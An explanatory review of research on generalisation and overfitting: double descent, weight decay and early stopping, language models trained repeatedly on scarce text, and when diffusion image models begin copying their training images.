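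In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this pattern *double descent*. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training set, and then falls again. They trained a two-layer network with fixed random weights in its first layer on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 hidden units it had no predictive ability, while much larger networks did better than the best small one. When they trained all of a network's weights on 4,000 digits, the error had a similar peak at about 40,000 weights, or one for each combination of example and class. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces the effect to at least 1989.

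In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in larger networks by varying their width and replacing some labels with random wrong ones. They used Adam for the ResNets and transformers and SGD for the convolutional networks listed here, without weight decay.

| Network and data | Labels made wrong | Peak as the network gets wider? | Peak during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
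| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | No, only a plateau | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | None | No | No |
| Five-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer, translation | None | Yes | No |

The peak during training appears in networks large enough to fit the whole training set. Test error falls at first, rises as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and then falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues cover both kinds of peak by defining a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks where this number is close to the training set's size. Longer training raises the effective complexity, while wrong labels lower it, which moves the peak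 to wider networks.

More data also moves the peak to wider networks, so it can make a given network worse. Some translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues suggest that when many solutions fit the training data exactly, SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels and still generalises well. The training method has to select a good solution from among them, but it doesn't have to be SGD. Adam produced the same pattern, and Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests, which average many decision trees and don't use gradient descent.

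### Removing the peak with a penalty

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that a well-chosen penalty on the squared weights removes the peak in one kind of linear regression. The inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all d directions, and the best penalty strength is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖²,

where β is the vector of true weights. With 500 inputs, σ = 0.5 and true weights of length 1, λ is 125. With this penalty, adding examples never increases the expected test error, whereas without one the error peaks at around 500 examples. A similar theorem covers growing models, if the penalty is tuned for each size.

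Weight decay had nearly the same effect in five-layer convolutional networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise. When the weight decay strength was tuned for each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks got wider. No single strength was best for every width.

Tuning the penalty doesn't always stop the error from rising as training examples are added. In a counterexample with two input features, the common feature has exact labels and the rare one has labels of +20 or −20 at random. The rare feature needs a strong penalty and the common one needs a weak one, but the same penalty applies to both. Even with the best penalty, the expected error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

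The peak therefore results mostly from too little regularisation, and models that avoid it generally don't fit their labels exactly. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that common training practices, including early stopping, may explain why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Stopping before the network fits the noise

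Early stopping can act much like a penalty on the weights. In linear regression with very small steps, training for a total time T (the sum of all step sizes) completes a share 1 − e^(−sT) of the fit in a direction where the loss has curvature s. At T = 5, the fit is 99% complete in a direction with curvature 1 but only 5% complete in one with curvature 0.01. If the signal lies mainly in the high-curvature directions, stopping then keeps nearly all of it and leaves out most of the noise in the low-curvature ones. A penalty λ on the squared weights completes a share s/(s + λ), which also favours high-curvature directions.

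A similar separation occurs in neural networks. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) shows that gradient descent effectively ignores wrong labels while the weights are close to their starting values. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues, who observed that accuracy on correctly labelled examples peaks before a network has fitted the wrong labels.

Mallinar and colleagues measured the benefit of stopping early by training ResNets to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers. Networks stopped at the best moment approached zero error on correct test labels as the training set grew, even when a sizeable share of the training labels was wrong. The error did not approach zero when training continued until the networks fitted every label, and it was roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels.

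In another experiment, the right answer was always 1, and the training labels included noise with variance 1. Early in training, the network almost reached the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below 1, it could only be fitting noise, and its test error rose for the rest of the run.

People usually decide when to stop training by tracking the error on held-out examples, which don't need perfect labels. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of e has a measured error rate of 0.1 + 0.8e, which is lowest when e is lowest.

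Stopping training when test error first reaches a minimum isn't always best. In some experiments by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues with 10% wrong labels, test error ended lower after the second descent than at its first minimum. The network may still have been learning real patterns while it memorised the wrong labels. Early stopping usually removed double descent in their experiments, but not for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise.

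Gradient descent clearly contributes to generalisation when training is stopped early, because it tends to fit correct labels before wrong ones. With noisy data, a network stopped before it fits the wrong labels often generalises better than one trained to a minimum of the training loss. The stopped network has not reached a minimum, so this benefit does not come from selecting among minima.

### Whether neural networks are special

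In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that none of these effects is peculiar to neural networks. In his account, a model can show them if it is flexible enough to fit anything and has a soft preference for simple solutions.

One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, with the penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers of x, so if the data lie on a line, the model fits a line. If the labels are pure noise, the model uses the high powers to fit them too. A Gaussian process can likewise fit CIFAR-10 exactly when some of the labels have been altered, but its test accuracy falls steadily as more labels are changed. Wilson calls this benign overfitting, although it looks tempered in Mallinar and colleagues' terms.

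Wilson also points to an old theorem that makes the argument precise. Choose a probability P(h) for every function h before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

Suppose a function that takes K bits to describe has P(h) = 2⁻ᴷ. For 50,000 two-class examples, zero training error, and δ = 1%, the theorem gives the following limits.

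| Training labels | Bits needed to fit them | Limit on test error |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that takes 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 8% |
| The same rule with 10% of labels wrong | about 24,000 | 41% |
| Random | about 50,000 | 59%, which is useless |

The limit depends on the function the model has learned, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on all the functions it could have learned. The limit is therefore compatible with a network that fits random labels and also generalises from real ones. It is loose for noisy labels, since nearest neighbour has only 18% error on them. It can be tighter for real networks. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

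This is a convincing case that generalisation despite a perfect fit needs no new theory, but it explains much less about SGD. The theorem holds however the function was found, so it can explain why a simple function generalises but not why training found a simple one. The preference for simplicity comes from an explicit penalty in the polynomial and from the prior in the Gaussian process. In linear regression, the preference for small weights can come from gradient descent itself, if it starts at zero.

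Wilson separately claims that SGD's implicit biases are not necessary for generalisation, because good solutions occupy far more volume than bad ones. He supports this with the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues and the Guess and Check experiments of Chiang and colleagues. But Geiping and colleagues still used gradient descent, and later results from Peleg and Hein weaken the evidence from Guess and Check.

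## Language and image generators trained repeatedly on the same data

Almost all the networks discussed so far were trained on the same examples many times. Developers have usually trained large language models in a single pass, using each text about once. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the usual −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

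In a single pass through the data, every batch is new to the model, so its loss on each batch before learning from it estimates its loss on new text. The model never comes close to fitting its training set exactly. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with a billion weights would train on 20 billion tokens. Such a model isn't overparameterised, so it makes little sense to ask which of many exact fits SGD finds. SGD could still have a useful bias, because different routes through weight space might lead to better or worse functions.

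### Training in a single pass

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small-batch noise biases training towards solutions that generalise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and GPT-2 on web text. When the networks trained repeatedly on a smaller data set, small batches eventually gave a lower loss on new data. When the networks saw each example only once, large batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps.

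Comparing runs by steps favours large batches, since each step then uses more new examples. To avoid this problem, Vyas and colleagues also started runs with small batches and switched to large ones partway through. The loss quickly dropped, then followed the same curve as in a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time for GPT-2. If the noise had led the network to a different part of the loss landscape, the curves should have stayed different. The networks also made similar predictions once the noise levels were equal. Vyas and colleagues conclude that in a single pass SGD follows roughly the path of noiseless gradient descent, and that small batches only reduce the computation per step. The bias that Smith and colleagues derived for small batches may still exist here, but it seems too weak to matter.

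Weight decay does help in a single pass over the data, but apparently not by limiting overfitting. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss.

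D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay works by changing the effective step size. Adam's steps have roughly the same length however large the weights are, so if the weights are half as large, a step changes their direction about twice as much. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step changes their direction more. They confirmed this by training without weight decay and adjusting the step size to have the same effect, which reproduced the whole loss curve. This worked only with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format common for language models, training without weight decay could break down.

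D'Angelo and colleagues also studied image networks that train for many passes, where weight decay does reduce test error. Some of these networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, depending on the step size early in training, so small weights alone can't explain the benefit. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero, which maintains the noise in SGD, and that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs change little when the weights change. If they are right, weight decay is an explicit regulariser that works here partly by strengthening an implicit bias, and experiments that switch it off also weaken that bias.

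*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the gap between training and validation loss shrinks steadily as weight decay increases. This qualifies the claim that weight decay doesn't regularise language models.

### When the text runs out

Single-pass training needs a growing supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and computing power grows fourfold for pre-training, the main phase of training on general text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked in that paper how to get the best model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights, so the larger models had several weights per token.

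With the usual weight decay of 0.1, overfitting returned. As a model with 300 million weights made more passes through the text, its training loss kept falling, but its validation loss fell and then rose. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, step size and number of passes together for each model.

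| Weights | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, validation loss always fell as models got larger, closely following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of weights in billions. The loss for an infinitely large model would therefore be 3.43.

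Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The models that worked best in an average had trained for about twice as many passes as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so each one overfitted more. Averaging probably helps because models from different random starts overfit in different ways, so some of their errors cancel.

The next table compares the methods at 200 million tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and a perplexity of 31 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

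| Method | Validation loss | Perplexity | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size and passes | 3.75 | 43 | 1 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay, limit for large models | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29 times |
| Averages of many models, limit for large models | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but models that Kim and colleagues trained came fairly close. The best single model matched the benefit of having 2.09 times as much text, and an average of five models matched the benefit of having 3.75 times as much.

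Weight decay matters far more here than in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues. One reason may be that text is unpredictable, which makes it similar to data with wrong labels. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. A model that predicts these odds has an average loss of 0.67. A model that was trained on one example of the phrase, and now gives 99% to the word in that example and 1% to the other, has an average loss of 2.2. A model could in principle memorise its training texts and still predict sensible odds for new ones, but the models with standard weight decay did not.

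Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, while accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, so a rising validation loss can exaggerate how much worse the model's best guesses have become. In this case, though, lower losses did come with better answers. On three sets of test questions, the best average of models outscored the best model with standard weight decay by about 9%.

### How much repetition is worth

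Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much less a model learns from text it has already seen. If two passes over a billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion different tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one. In their experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to a half after about

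2.7·(D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of training tokens including repeats and N is the number of weights. This gives about 5 passes at 20 tokens per weight and 11 at 300.

Too many passes over the same text can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the model ended with a higher loss than after a single pass. For a fixed amount of text, larger models reached this point sooner. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

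Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the cost of repetition with an extra term in the formula for the loss. In its simplest form, the term is

P·R·N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of different tokens and P measures how prone the training method is to overfitting. Doubling the model or halving the text therefore doubles the cost of each extra pass. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%.

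Strong weight decay raised the loss in single-pass training, so it helps only with enough repetition or a large enough model. With 500 million tokens and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, perplexity was 18.5 with standard weight decay and 18.8 with strong. With three times as many operations, it was 18.2 with standard weight decay and 16.6 with strong. The higher single-pass loss is compatible with D'Angelo and colleagues' finding that a little weight decay is better than none in a single pass.

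Overfitting can be severe when text is very scarce. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text.

In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, the smaller of two models, with 134 million weights, reached its lowest validation loss of 4.97 after about five passes over the training data. After 32 passes the loss had risen to 7.80, so the typical probability the model gave to the right token had fallen by a factor of 17. Replacing some input tokens with random ones during training reduced the final loss to 6.42.

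Random changes to the input can also add to the benefit of weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay lowered the validation loss of a model with 257 million weights from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding copies of the text with some tokens hidden improved models of every size, and the researchers estimate that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

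### Small batches help again

Small-batch noise did not help in single-pass training, but it seems to help when training repeats the same text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a billion tokens and tuned the step size, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The table gives the lowest validation loss for batches of 512 and 64 text sequences.

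| Weights | Batches of 512 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Tripling the model from 474 million weights lowered the loss by 0.12 with small batches but hardly helped with large ones. A lack of steps can't explain the large-batch result, because training loss with large batches eventually fell below that with small batches, while validation loss stayed higher. However, models trained with batches of 16 did worse and overfitted more than those trained with batches of 64. Smaller batches mean more steps per pass over the data, and at some point the effect of the extra steps outweighs any benefit from the noise.

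Min says the noise in small batches likely explains their advantage. However, attempts to get the same benefit in large-batch training, for example by adding structured noise to the gradients, gave no clear and consistent improvement. Geiping and colleagues had similar trouble replacing small batches with random noise in image networks, so small batches may have a systematic effect here too.

Other regularisers can partly replace small batches. Cutting the documents into new sequences at every pass lowered the loss of the largest model by 0.060 with batches of 512, but by only 0.006 with batches of 64. Weight decay also needed less tuning with small batches. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best for the largest model from the first pass to the last. Kim and colleagues needed about ten times as much weight decay for a similar model with the same batch size, but they had only a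 fifth as much text.

### Image generators that copy their training data

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns to estimate the random noise added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

If such a model fits its training set perfectly, it can only copy. Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the training set consists of 0 and 1. For a noisy number y, the guess at the original with the lowest average squared error is

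(Σxᵢwᵢ)/(Σwᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−(y − xᵢ)²/2σ²),

where the xᵢ are the training examples and σ is the strength of the noise. For y = 0.6, the best guess is 0.525 if σ is 1, and 0.99995 if σ is 0.1. As the noise disappears, the result therefore snaps to the nearest training example. If the real data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right guess at low noise would be about 0.6.

A classifier can fit its training data in many ways, but for a diffusion model only one function reaches the lowest possible training loss, because the random noise can produce any input. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that memorising and generalising are therefore incompatible for these models. Every exact fit copies the training data, so neither volume in parameter space nor a bias of SGD can select one that generalises. A model that produces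 new images must have stopped short of an exact fit, either because it is too small to reach one or because training ended first.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when a diffusion model begins to copy its training images. They trained a network with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, using SGD with momentum. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

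The generated images became good after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The model started copying its training images later, after about 300 steps per image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. With 32,768 images, training and test loss were still close after 11 million steps. The period in which the model produces good new images therefore gets longer in proportion to the size of the training set.

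Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later in proportion to the number of training images, even with full-batch training, where the model sees every image at every step. Seeing each image less often therefore can't be the only reason that copying starts later with more images.

They explain that the perfect fit combines a smooth part, nearly the same for any large sample of faces, with a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. In the example with single numbers, the best guess at low noise jumps from each training example to the next, so 1,000 examples require 999 jumps. Networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones, and more examples make the jagged part finer and slower to learn. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two separate time scales in a simplified model with random, fixed weights in its first layer. As in linear regression, gradient descent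 fits the smooth part first because that part corresponds to directions of high curvature.

These results support the claim that gradient descent reaches generalising solutions before overfitting ones, but not that it ends at them. A single run, with the loss function and settings unchanged, first produces new faces and later copies faces from the training data. Training loss keeps falling in between, so the generalising solution is a stage on the way to a minimum, not a minimum itself. Small networks that learn arithmetic can memorise first and generalise later, so the order depends on the task.

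### Stopping in time

When a model finds a solution that generalises before one that overfits, the length of training decides which it ends with. The same is true of classifiers trained on data with wrong labels, but a classifier trained for too long may still be fairly accurate, whereas an image generator ends up producing nothing new. Marion and Wu think the main reason large image generators mostly don't copy their training images is that copying starts late on large data sets and training stops before then. At 300 steps per image, copying would begin after 30 billion steps on a set of 100 million images, but nobody has tested whether this proportion holds at anything like that size.

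Marion and Wu confirmed the proportion for 2,048 to 16,384 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In their experiments, copying began after a roughly constant number of passes for batches of 16 to 128 images. If Bonnaire and colleagues are right, this can't hold for full batches, where each step is one pass and the number of passes before copying grows with the data set. Smaller batches and larger steps also improved the best images generated before copying began. Any bias from these settings therefore acts during training, while most theories of flat minima describe where training ends.

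It is hard to tell from the usual quality scores when to stop training, because they compare the overall statistics of generated and real images, and copies of the training images have nearly the right statistics. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the scores were almost the same whether the generated images were compared with training or test images, even after the model had started to copy. The loss on test images, however, starts to rise when copying begins.

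Larger models start copying their training images sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the number of training steps it took to produce good images and the number it took to start copying. The period in which it produced good images without copying was therefore also half as long. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger models also need more training images before they generalise instead of memorising. If the training set is large enough for a given model, the model can't represent the jagged function that copying requires, so it doesn't copy however long it is trained.

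Models also start copying some images earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models copy the most typical examples first, even when the training set has no duplicates. A model that generates mostly new images may therefore already reproduce some of its training data, as researchers have observed in large generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E.
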